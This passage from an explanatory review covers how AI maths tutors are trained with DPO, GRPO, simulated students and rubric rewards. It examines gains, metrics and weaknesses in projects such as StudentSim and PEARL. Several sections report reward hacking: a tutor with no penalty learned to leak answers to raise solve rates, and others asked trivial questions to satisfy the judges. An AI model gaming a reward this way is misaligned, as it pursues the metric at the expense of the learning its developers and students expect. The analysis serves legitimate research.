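When DPO starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the tax question and halves that of the leaked answer. The loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5 but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1, so with the lower β, training keeps pushing the two replies' probabilities further apart. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1 because the model had to move well away from GPT-4o's style before predicted correctness would rise.

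### The gains and how to read them

The test used 3,101 tutor turns from 588 MathDial conversations. The table shows LLMKT's average prediction, how often replies passed two of the rubric items, and the overall rubric score out of 10.

| Tutor | Predicted correctness | Gives a useful hint | Withholds the final answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 6.97 |
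| GPT-4o, with the criteria in its prompt | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the criteria in its prompt | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 7.20 |
| Llama after SFT on the human messages | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 4.73 |
| Llama after distillation from GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 8.93 |
| Llama after distillation and DPO | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 9.37 |

After DPO, a small open model matched GPT-4o on the rubric and exceeded it on predicted correctness by 16 percentage points, or about a third. Most of the rubric gain came from distillation before DPO, but DPO produced nearly all of the gain in predicted correctness.

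However, LLMKT and GPT-4o ranked the training pairs and also scored the test, so the model was tested on the same measures it was trained on. The withholding scores also do little to distinguish the tutors, since every tutor passes at least 90% of the time.

An example from the paper shows what the model learned. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student correctly says that each dozen makes two half dozens, but then mistakes the $60 in revenue for profit.

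| Tutor | Reply | Predicted correctness | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Reminds the student that Chloe had to buy the strawberries, and says to try again | 0.33 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Works out the cost and profit for half a dozen, and asks for the total profit | 0.59 | 10 |
| DPO model | Suggests finding what Chloe paid for half a dozen, and asks for $50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 |

The student forgot to subtract the cost. Only the human teacher says so plainly, and that reply gets the lowest marks. The DPO model's reply mentions what Chloe paid, but its question requires a division that the student could get right without seeing the mistake. The division is also unnecessary, because $60 minus $50 gives the profit on a dozen. GPT-4o gave its own reply full marks, although Scarlatos and colleagues say that it provides half of the solution.

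The team reads the example more favourably, as the model setting a concrete task the student can manage. They found such tasks throughout the replies and say that most are harder than simple arithmetic. One reply asks how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute, so the student has to work out what to do with the numbers. The model also asked questions more often than the other tutors, which tended to tell the student what to do. When answers were partly correct, the model and GPT-4o sometimes ignored the student's progress and focused on an irrelevant error.

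The team also varied λ on 500 turns. As expected, raising it generally increased predicted correctness and lowered the rubric score. But raising it from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted correctness further, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the rubric score. Including a little of each signal seems to help with the other. The team suggests a value between 0.5 and 0.75.

Two university student volunteers judged 50 turns from ten conversations without knowing who had written each reply. They ranked the three replies to each turn by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. The DPO model had the best average rank, at 1.75, compared with 2.12 for the human teachers and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also scored highest on the rubric, with 8.55 compared with 7.36 for the teachers and 8.07 for GPT-4o. All of these differences were statistically significant.

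But the two judges hardly agreed. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and LLMKT's correlation with them averaged 0.08. The judges' rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that the task is subjective and that LLMKT scored many replies almost equally. This may explain the low correlations, but the results still provide almost no evidence that LLMKT can predict which of several replies will help a particular student, and the method depends on that ability.

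### Writing the worse reply to order

The four candidates in that project differed in length, tone and accuracy. Petukhova and colleagues dropped the student prediction and used pairs of replies that differ in only one respect, much as Petukhova and Kochmar had for their reward model. Language models wrote the wrong solutions that served as the students' work. GPT-5 replied to each solution, and GPT-4.1 made five worse versions of that reply, each worse on a different one of the team's five criteria. This gave 29,390 pairs.

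In one problem, a student means to add 12 to both sides of an equation and then multiply it by 8, but adds the resulting 96 only on the right. In the good reply, the tutor asks for the exact equation after adding 12, and then which side gets the 96. In the untargeted version, the tutor only reminds the student to combine like terms carefully, and in the revealing version, the tutor works through to the answer. In the unclear version, the tutor asks more loosely what the student gets after adding 12 and what happens after multiplying by 8. This is arguably just as good, since the student still has to redo the step that went wrong. The team noticed many of the "unclear" replies were harmless paraphrases and gave those pairs half weight in the DPO loss.

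It also added a small term to the loss that rewards the model for assigning the good reply a high probability. Ordinary DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so it can fall even when the good reply becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the bad reply drops faster.

Ten annotators compared replies from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, at different stages of training, with about 35 comparisons per pair of models. They preferred the SFT version to the untrained one 68% of the time and the DPO version to GPT-5 54% of the time. They preferred the DPO version to the SFT version only 35% of the time. Because they could also declare a tie, the SFT version did not necessarily win more often, but this result makes the evidence for the DPO stage rather weak.

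When annotators compared the small model with GPT-5, they most often marked GPT-5 down for revealing the final answer. GPT-5's prompt for writing the training data told it not to do that, but the team's prompt for the trained tutors has no such rule. It seems likely that GPT-5 got the tutors' prompt in the test, in which case it was not told to withhold the answer.

The team compared SFT and DPO in nine set-ups, which varied the model and whether the prompt included the correct solution or said whether the student was right. DPO made replies to *wrong* solutions more accurate in seven set-ups, but it made replies to *correct* solutions less accurate in eight, a side effect the team doesn't discuss. The drop is probably because every DPO pair began with a student's mistake. It was largest for GPT-4.1-nano, whose accuracy on correct solutions fell from 93% to 63%. When a student had correctly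 calculated the cost of 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 each, the SFT version said well done, but the DPO version asked whether the student meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23, which are equal.

A later run on Qwen3-8B avoided this. The team added 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply had altered numbers, and accuracy rose from 40% after SFT to 57% on wrong solutions, and from 78% to 82% on correct ones. DPO seems to need pairs that show a specific fault in order to correct it. None of the five criteria covers a recipe that leaves out the final number, so training on these pairs would do little to discourage one.

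### Four right answers and no thinking

Both projects score one reply at a time. A tutor could do well on every turn and still do all of the student's thinking, for example by asking these questions about the shirt:

1. What is 25% of $40?
2. What is $40 minus $10?
3. What is 10% of $30?
4. What is $30 plus $3?

The student will probably answer all four questions correctly and arrive at $33, which the tutor never stated. LLMKT would probably predict a correct answer each time, and each question passes the withholding item. But the four questions together give the student the whole procedure, so the student never has to decide which price the tax applies to and will probably subtract the percentages again on the next shirt.

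The training conversations can't reveal this problem because they are fixed. Each one stops at a point that a human teacher had reached, and the tutor writes a single message. LLMKT then returns a probability instead of a student's answer, so the tutor never has to deal with the results of its own question. The test worked the same way. In real use, the tutor's earlier messages make up half the conversation, and a tutor that has already asked three tiny questions may be in a situation MathDial's teachers never created. The pairs also cover only the four replies collected in advance, so DPO can't favor a productive question if none of the four asks one.

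MathDial's results give another reason for doubt. Its human teachers led most of their simulated students to the right answer without stating it first. But the teachers' messages, scored one at a time, rate lower on the rubric than those of an untrained Llama model. A short "try again" looks like poor teaching in isolation, but it may be reasonable from a teacher who will read the student's next attempt.

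*The Assistance Dilemma* makes the general objection that this kind of preference training rewards only short-term helpfulness, while the benefit of withholding an answer comes later. *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment* (2026) tries to fix this within preference training. It addresses tutors whose scaffolding breaks down over a long conversation, and it weights preferences according to how the whole dialogue goes. It also tries to shape the model's internal representations, arguing that the problem involves more than choosing between two replies.

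*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* moves further from optimizing single replies. It condenses the conversation into a short description of the student's state, then trains the tutor to choose the kind of move in each state that helps the student eventually solve the problem independently. Under that goal, the tutor can still be rewarded for asking the tax question when the student answers "the $40", provided that the wrong answer helps the student get to $33 later.

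## Reinforcement learning with a simulated student

A tutor can learn from the effects of its questions only if a student answers them during training. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, David Dinucu-Jianu, Jakub Macina and colleagues used a second language model as the student. The tutor holds a whole conversation with the student, and the reward depends on whether the student can solve the problem afterwards and whether model judges approve of the teaching. The method needs only mathematics problems with known answers, not human tutoring data.

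### The conversation and its reward

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and the student is Llama 3.1 8B. The student is told to let the teacher guide it and that it will be tested at the end. The team took 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems from a collection called Big-Math, keeping only those that Llama had solved in between 1% and 60% of 64 attempts. Unlike SocraTeach's Student, which had to act out its weaknesses, this student really can't solve most of the problems alone, averaging about 25%. The tutor isn't given the answers, and before training it could solve only about 66% of the problems itself.

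Half of the conversations open with the student's attempt and half with the tutor. They run for at most 16 turns, and the tutor can end them sooner. Llama then reads each conversation and writes eight complete solutions. The share with the right answer is the *post-dialogue solve rate*, r_sol.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judges the conversation twice with each of two prompts. With the leakage prompt, it rejects a tutor that gives the answer at the start, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the solution without involving the student. With the "helpfulness" prompt, which is mostly about style, it rejects long messages, unnatural conversation, mixed languages and tutors who do most of the talking. Neither prompt tells it to check whether a question addresses the student's mistake. r_ped is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise.

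The reward for the conversation is

r = r_sol + λ(r_ped − 1).

Here λ is a penalty, whereas in the previous section it balanced two scores. An accepted conversation gets its full solve rate, and a rejected one gets its solve rate minus λ. With λ = 0, the judges have no effect. In a "hard" variant, a rejected conversation gets −λ however well the student does afterwards. The reward also includes small bonuses and penalties for format, such as 0.1 for ending a conversation before the limit.

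### How GRPO uses the rewards

The team trained the tutor with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The tutor holds eight separate conversations about the same problem, and each conversation's *advantage* is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tutor's messages more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the comparison is between conversations about the same problem, the tutor gets no credit for a problem being easy. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on this part of the training.

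For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the tutor wrote, GRPO tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the conversation. The clip removes the incentive to push ρ further once it has moved more than ε in the rewarded direction. A weak penalty, with a weight of 0.001, discourages drift from the original model.

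The training loss excludes the student's tokens and gives all of the tutor's tokens in a conversation the same A. A pointless question in a successful conversation is therefore reinforced as strongly as a question that helped. The tutor can learn the difference only over many conversations, and only if pointless questions appear more often in the unsuccessful ones.

This method keeps producing new conversations with the latest version of the tutor, unlike DPO on stored pairs. One training run took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost roughly $400.

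### Four conversations about the shirt

Suppose the tutor has four conversations with the student who wrote $34. In one, it asks which price the shop charges the tax on. In another, it sets the four small sums from the previous section, beginning with "What is 25% of $40?" In the remaining two, it gives the recipe or asks only what the student could do differently. With invented solve rates and verdicts, the rewards and advantages are:

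| Conversation | Correct solutions | Judges | Reward, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.75 | Advantage, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 6 of 8 | Accept | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Four small sums | 8 of 8 | Accept | 1.00 | +0.71 | 1.00 | +1.17 |
| Recipe | 8 of 8 | Reject | 1.00 | +0.71 | 0.25 | −0.83 |
| Vague question | 2 of 8 | Accept | 0.25 | −1.41 | 0.25 | −0.83 |

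At λ = 0.75, the mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.375, so the tax question's advantage is (0.75 − 0.5625) / 0.375, or 0.5. With the penalty, training discourages the recipe instead of encouraging it. In the hard variant, the recipe's reward would be −0.75.

But the small sums score highest at both weights. The student does something at every turn, so a judge could easily accept the conversation even though the tutor chose every step. The team noticed that tutors trained with a low penalty sometimes took this shortcut, asking questions like "2+3=?" A higher λ helps only if the judges reject such conversations. They may often have missed them, since the stricter judge in *The Assistance Dilemma* found that this team's tutor gave away the solution in most lessons.

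### What the training achieved

The table shows results on the 500 test problems. The gain is the student's solve rate after the conversation minus its solve rate without the tutor, in percentage points. A different model, Gemma 3 27B, judged the leaks. The last column is the average score from MathTutorBench's reward model, which the team did not use in training.

| Tutor | Gain | Conversations with a leak | Teaching score |
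|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| SocraticLM (Qwen version) | 15.9 | 40.4% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 38.7 | 61.0% | 1.8 |
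| DeepSeek V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% | 5.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give answers away, which is the best way to raise the solve rate. With λ = 0.75, it more than doubled the untrained model's gain while leaking about a third as often. It achieved about two-thirds of the gain of Qwen 72B, a model ten times larger, with a sixth of the leaks. However, the leak rate was higher at λ = 1.0 and 1.25 than at 0.75, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs.

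Both parts of the reward mattered. When the team removed the solve rate from the hard variant's reward, leaving only the judges' approval, leaks fell from 5.3% to 3.4%, but the gain also fell, from 12.6 points to 7.6. The team also fine-tuned one model on conversations the judges had accepted and trained another on preference pairs of whole conversations. Both models leaked in about 36% of conversations, more than the untrained model.

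The team says its tutor almost matches LearnLM. At λ = 1.5 the student gains far more than with either LearnLM model, but the tutor leaks the answer more and its teaching score is clearly lower. LearnLM may withhold too much, as the team suggests. The comparison also favours the small tutor because it was trained with the same simulated student, Llama, in conversations of the same length. A more patient Socratic tutor could run out of turns before Llama made progress.

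The team's own example of good teaching contains errors that these figures can miss. A student meant to square a number on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9. The number was 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with λ = 0.75 leaks a wrong answer by saying that it "would have been 81". It adds that "we're not giving the answer away" and then asks for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor praises the student for working it out alone. DeepSeek V3 reached 6,561 on the same problem but did all the work itself.

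The effect of training on the tutor's own problem solving depends on the version. The hard variant with λ = 1.0 fell from 86.8% to 86.1% on GSM8K and lost 1.8 points on MATH500, a set of harder problems. When the tutor could write private notes before each message, it lost 1.5 points on GSM8K and gained 1.4 on MATH500. SFT lowered the scores far more, by about 7 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH500. The team concludes that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning, but it didn't run these tests on the λ = 0.75 tutor. On MathTutorBench, that tutor's problem-solving accuracy fell from 87% before training to 79% after.

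### What a gain in solve rate measures

The conversation doesn't change Llama's parameters. Llama rereads the conversation and solves the same problem again, so the gain measures whether the conversation contained what Llama needed to solve it. The four small sums would pass that test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a later test on new problems, and that they haven't tried the tutor with real students. Their simulated student is also a single model told to cooperate, so the leak rates may not hold for a student who keeps demanding the answer.

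The reward also needs a problem with one checkable answer. Sidney Tio and colleagues, in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, object that this rules out open-ended subjects, and that conversations of 16 to 20 turns are too short for deeper learning. They train only the choice of which topic to teach next, and use an ordinary language model for the conversation. Their simulated student in training is a formula. Its chance of answering correctly rises in proportion to its practice on a topic, but stays at zero until it has mastered the topics that come before. This is enough to train the choice of topic, but the student doesn't use language, so it can't be used to test whether one question is better than another.

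A simulated student also doesn't have to be realistic in every way to be useful in GRPO. If it were too capable after every conversation, and this raised every reward by the same amount, the advantages wouldn't change. But training suffers if the student causes conversations to be ranked wrongly. For example, a student that rechecks everything after any hint would do as well after the vague question as after the tax question, so training wouldn't favor the better question.

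### How simulated students differ from real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, the Eedi study by Scarlatos and colleagues that found models rarely repeat a real student's mistake, also compared several ways of simulating a student. The data came from 1,911 chats, and the table shows how well each model's messages matched the real ones. The simplest prompt was a lightly edited version of the student prompt from *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. The team ran it on GPT-4.1, so its results apply to the prompting method but not directly to the Llama student.

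| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Right or wrong when the student was | Same mistake | Similarity in meaning (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1, with a personality profile | 53% | 60% | 3% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the student's behaviour in this chat | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning before it replies | 58% | 59% | 1% | 0.60 |
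| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on real chats | 67% | 57% | 7% | 0.74 |
| The same model after DPO | 68% | 58% | 5% | 0.74 |

The summary in the third row gives the simulated student an advantage, because the model that wrote it had read the whole chat, including the real student's errors. Even with this summary, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the real student less than a fifth of the time. The prompted students were slightly better than the fine-tuned ones at matching when real students were right or wrong, but mostly because both they and real students usually answer correctly. Three people with mathematics teaching experience checked 190 turns and found broadly the same pattern.

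The prompted students also ask for information too often and seldom write a bare acknowledgement or drift off topic. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven even after seeing an example chat. When a tutor offered to leave a student to enter the answer, the real student wrote "yes" and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." The student in the calculator conversation opens with a 40-word explanation of perfect squares. Training a tutor only with students like these does little to prepare it for children who send replies such as "idk".

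Fine-tuning on real chats helps with style and behaviour, but the fine-tuned students wrote even less than real ones, about two words a message, and all sounded much alike. Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator could score, since the same student might answer differently on another day. They also compared single messages, so we can't tell from their study whether a more realistic student would rank whole conversations better, which is what matters for training a tutor.

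### StudentSim: simulators trained on real learners

In *StudentSim* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues try to build a better simulated student from records of real learners and then use it to train a tutor. Their simulators are versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model. They first train one simulator per subject, using records from 100 chess players, 200 English learners and 200 mathematics students. They then train a separate simulator for each of 60 individuals by training further on that person's own records, which number 1,000 for each chess player, 73 for each English learner and 153 for each mathematics student.

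The team measures two abilities in the simulator. *Behavioural fidelity* is how well it predicts what the person did without help, such as the chess move they played. *Guidance responsiveness* is how often it gives the correct answer after being shown the person's mistake and a tutor's comment.

| Subject | Individuals | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
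|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 30 | 0.515 | 0.232 | 0.907 | 0.719 |
| English writing | 15 | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.642 | 0.595 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.918 | 0.710 |

StudentSim wins every comparison, but only its lead in chess fidelity is large. Part of that lead comes from Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves and scores 0.454 by itself. StudentSim's prompt included the five moves Maia2 rated most likely, but GPT-5.4's prompt did not. In mathematics, the simulator chooses among four answers, one of which is the student's own. The students had answered 70.6% of the test problems correctly, so a program that solved every problem would score about 0.71, higher than StudentSim, without simulating the students.

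Responsiveness is an even weaker measure of realism. It counts how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance, but the data doesn't include what the real chess players or mathematics students did after receiving guidance. Language models wrote the guidance for these two subjects. A simulator that corrects itself 92% of the time may just learn too easily, as the prompted simulators did. Yang and colleagues argue that a training signal requires a student who responds to good guidance, and leave the comparison with real students to future studies. StudentSim does at least respond less to Socratic questions than to direct correction. In chess, it found the right move 76% of the time after questions and over 99% of the time after an explanation that named the move.

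### The chess tutor

To test the simulator as a source of rewards, the team trained a chess tutor based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which can read an image of the board. They fine-tuned the tutor on example advice, then trained it with 20 steps of GRPO. For each of a real player's bad moves, the tutor writes advice and the simulator chooses a new move. The reward depends on how much better the new move is according to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The team used the simulator trained on all 100 players rather than the simulators of individual players, so this experiment doesn't test whether imitating a particular person helps.

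Eight competitive players compared this tutor with one trained with GPT-5.4 choosing the student's moves and with the version trained only with SFT. They didn't know which tutor had written which advice. The table averages 74 sets of ratings over 30 positions.

| Training | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers Socratic teaching (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
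| SFT only | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| SFT, then GRPO with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| SFT, then GRPO with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor came first on all three measures, but its reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 tutor's reward lacked. One lowered the reward when the advice seemed to misdescribe the board, and the other when it didn't seem Socratic. Under the reward formula, advice with no sign of Socratic style would keep only about 14% of its reward for a better move. The biggest improvements were in accuracy and Socratic fit, which these two parts target directly. On general guidance, the StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 tutor by a much smaller margin of 0.23 points.

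Yang and colleagues say that their comparison isolates the effect of the reward. They credit the simulator with all three gains because the extra checks for errors and style use its internal representations, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But a developer could check advice for errors and style in other ways. The team used a chess rule checker and GPT-5.4 to label examples for the error detector. To show how much the realistic student contributes, researchers would need to train a tutor on StudentSim's moves alone, or on GPT-5.4's moves with similar checks added.

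Chess advice is also a long way from Socratic tutoring. The tutor writes one message about one position and never handles a reply. Stockfish can score every legal move, so even a small improvement earns some reward, but nobody has a comparable scale for a student's half-formed idea about percentages. The reward for a better move doesn't penalise the tutor for naming that move. Only the style check discourages this, and it tests whether the message sounds Socratic, not whether the player still has something to work out. The raters judged the text, and nobody tested whether any player improved.

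The same experiment in mathematics would need a different kind of simulator. StudentSim's mathematics students answer only with a letter from A to D, so their answers could show whether a hint led to the right option, but they couldn't explain their reasoning to the tutor, as in "I thought the tax was on the $40." PEARL also trains its tutor by reinforcement learning and has its own student simulator.

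## PEARL: a rubric used as the reward

*PEARL* is a 2026 project from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK. Its student writes ordinary messages, unlike StudentSim's mathematics students. A model judge then scores the whole lesson on eight criteria, and those scores are the tutor's reward. PEARL therefore trains the tutor with a rubric similar to LearnLM's, which Google's experts used to test a finished model.

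### A student whose knowledge and habits are separate

PEARL stores what the simulated student knows separately from how the student behaves, because telling a model to play a weak student mixes up the two. Before the lesson, a language model lists the pieces of knowledge that the problem requires, and fixed rules link each piece to the ones it depends on. The student has a mastery level for each piece and a profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, self-expression and attention.

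For the shirt, the list might contain finding a percentage, subtracting a discount, and charging tax on the reduced price. The student who wrote $34 has mastered the first two but not the third. When the tutor asks which price the shop charges the tax on, the simulator first selects the student's next action, such as attempting an answer or asking for help, and then writes a message to match. A persistent student might guess "the $40?", while an inattentive one with the same gap might write "idk, can we do the next one". The simulator updates the mastery levels as the lesson goes on.

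This simulated student behaves in more varied ways than those of MathDial and SocraticLM, but it's not much harder to tell from a real one. When experts saw a real and a simulated message side by side, they picked out the real one 62% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for the other two simulators. The student also makes few mistakes. In 500 test dialogues, 66% of its turns after the opening message were correct attempts, under 5% were incorrect, and 1.7% showed a misconception. A tutor trained with this student probably gets little practice responding to mistakes like the one about the shirt.

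### Eight scores for one lesson

The judge sees the problem, a reference solution, the student's profile and the full conversation.

| Dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct explanations, calculations and feedback |
| Leakage control | Not giving the answer or a decisive step before the student has had a chance to reason |
| Completeness | Covering the necessary steps, dealing with mistakes and reaching the right answer |
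| Cognitive load | Short, clear and relevant messages |
| Socratic guidance | Good questions that leave the student as the main problem solver |
| Metacognition | Getting students to find their mistakes and explain or check their thinking, then summing up the method |
| Adaptivity | Changing approach when the student is stuck, and adjusting the difficulty |
| Emotional support | An encouraging tone that treats mistakes as chances to learn |

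PEARL's definition of leakage is stricter than most in earlier sections. The recipe for the shirt should fail because it supplies the decisive step. The four small sums could fail too, since the tutor does the core reasoning. The tutor may explain directly once the student has made enough attempts, remains stuck, or asks for an explanation, so a student who wants to skip the work can just ask.

The judge is Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 803,000 examples that Gemini-3-Pro labelled. On 300 pairs of lessons, it agreed with experienced teachers 82% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.1. MathTutorBench's scorer, which was trained on single replies, agreed only 51% of the time. On the pairs closest in quality, PEARL's judge agreed with the teachers 69% of the time. Training depends on comparing eight lessons that the same tutor gives the same student, and many of those are probably close in quality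 too.

PEARL also has a *completion gate*, which sets all eight scores to zero if the lesson is incomplete. Without it, a tutor could ask one friendly question about the shirt, stop, and score well for brevity, tone and withholding the answer. But the gate also creates an incentive to give answers away. If the student is still stuck near the limit of 15 turns, a tutor that gives the answer and finishes may lose most of its leakage score and some of its guidance score, while one that keeps asking questions and runs out of turns gets zero on all eight.

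### Why averaging lets one dimension dominate

GRPO calculates each lesson's advantage from a single reward. If a developer averages the eight scores to get that reward, the dimension whose scores vary most has the most influence on the result. The table shows this with invented scores on two dimensions for four lessons on the shirt.

| Lesson | Leakage control | Guidance | Advantage, scores averaged first | Advantage, dimensions normalised separately |
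|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, with poor questions | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |
| Vague question | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Recipe, then good questions | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Tax question | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.21 | +1 |

The leakage scores differ by 0.8 and the guidance scores by only 0.2, so leakage largely decides the averaged result. Training then encourages the vague question only because it doesn't reveal the answer. PEARL instead calculates an advantage for each dimension and averages the advantages. Both dimensions count equally, and training encourages only the tax question.

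*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalising them also loses information. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task with two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first attempt fails both. With ordinary GRPO, the second attempt gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Normalising each reward separately gives the second attempt twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one.

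They also found that if one goal is much easier than another, a model may optimize for the easy one even when the harder one has more weight. They recommend giving the reward for the easy goal only when the model has met the harder one. PEARL's gate has that form, but it depends on completion, which is one of the easiest of the eight goals. The untrained model already scored 92 out of 100 on it. Making the reward for tone depend on leakage control would be closer to what they recommend.

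By default, PEARL weights its criteria equally, so an encouraging tone counts as much as withholding the answer. Its formula allows other weights, including ones that vary with the student's state.

### Rounding scores and discouraging long lessons

Normalising each dimension separately can turn small fluctuations in the judge's scores into large advantages, because it means dividing by a tiny standard deviation when all eight lessons get nearly the same score. PEARL therefore rounds each dimension's score to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a score between 0.6 and 0.8 becomes 0.7.

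It then applies a penalty for length:

final score = ℓ + (r − ℓ) × γ^(N − N_min)

Here r is the rounded score and ℓ is the bottom of its bin. N is the number of turns in the lesson, N_min is the number in the shortest completed lesson of the group, and γ is a decay factor of at most 1.

Suppose a lesson on the shirt scores 0.74 for guidance and runs two turns longer than the shortest. The 0.74 becomes 0.7, in the bin that starts at 0.6. With PEARL's decay of 0.98, the final score is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.98², or about 0.696. However long the lesson runs, its score stays above 0.6, while the shortest completed lesson in the bin below gets 0.5. A tutor therefore can't raise its score on a dimension by skipping a useful question if that drops the lesson into a lower bin.

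Normalisation magnifies the small length penalty. When all eight lessons fall into the same bin, their rewards differ only because of length, so training may favour the shortest lesson as strongly as it would favour a much better one.

The tutor is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on 193,000 examples from lessons in which DeepSeek-V3.2 taught the simulated student. The team then trained the tutor with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio for the whole output instead of for each token.

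### What improved and what hardly did

The team tested the tutors on mathematics problems with simulated students. Another Gemini model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored the lessons out of 100. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were instructed to teach Socratically but had no PEARL training.

| Dimension | Base model | PEARL | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
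| Leakage control | 41.1 | 76.5 | 51.6 | 80.4 |
| Completeness | 92.2 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Cognitive load | 72.3 | 86.9 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Socratic guidance | 73.1 | 77.3 | 85.5 | 95.4 |
| Metacognition | 37.0 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 57.8 |
| Adaptivity | 60.9 | 73.5 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Emotional support | 90.7 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 98.3 |
| Average | 69.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

Leakage control and metacognition account for about two-thirds of the total gain. Socratic guidance, the dimension closest to asking productive questions, rose by only 4.2 points. The tutor improved much more at withholding answers than at choosing questions. Some of the metacognition gain may come from habits that need little understanding of the student, such as asking for an explanation at every turn and ending with a summary, but the scores don't measure how much.

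One of the paper's sample lessons has both kinds of question. The student has to decide which of three equations have the same graph. Two of them are y = x − 2 and y = (x² − 4)/(x + 2). The tutor asks what the student can do to the numerator to simplify the second equation, which more or less tells them to factor. The student does so, cancels x + 2 and gets y = x − 2. The tutor then asks whether this simplification needs any special condition, which is a productive question because the student had overlooked that x can't be −2 and has to work that out. But the tutor's next question, whether the two graphs would look "exactly identical", strongly suggests that they don't.

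Teachers also compared pairs of complete lessons without knowing which tutor had taught them. With ties counted as half a win, PEARL won 66% of comparisons with its base model, 43% with GPT-5.1 and 41% with Gemini-3-Flash. It won about 80% against MuduoLLM and 83% against InnoSpark, two open models built for education. The teachers ranked the tutors in much the same order as Gemini-3.1-Pro did, which makes the average scores Gemini-3.1-Pro gave more credible.

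### What each part contributed

The next table shows scores as PEARL's components are added one at a time. These scores come from the judge used in training, so they are higher than those in the previous table.

| Version | Leakage control | Guidance | Metacognition | Average | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.8 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| SFT on lessons with SocraticLM's student | 77.4 | 82.2 | 55.4 | 79.4 | 6.9 |
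| SFT on lessons with PEARL's student instead | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
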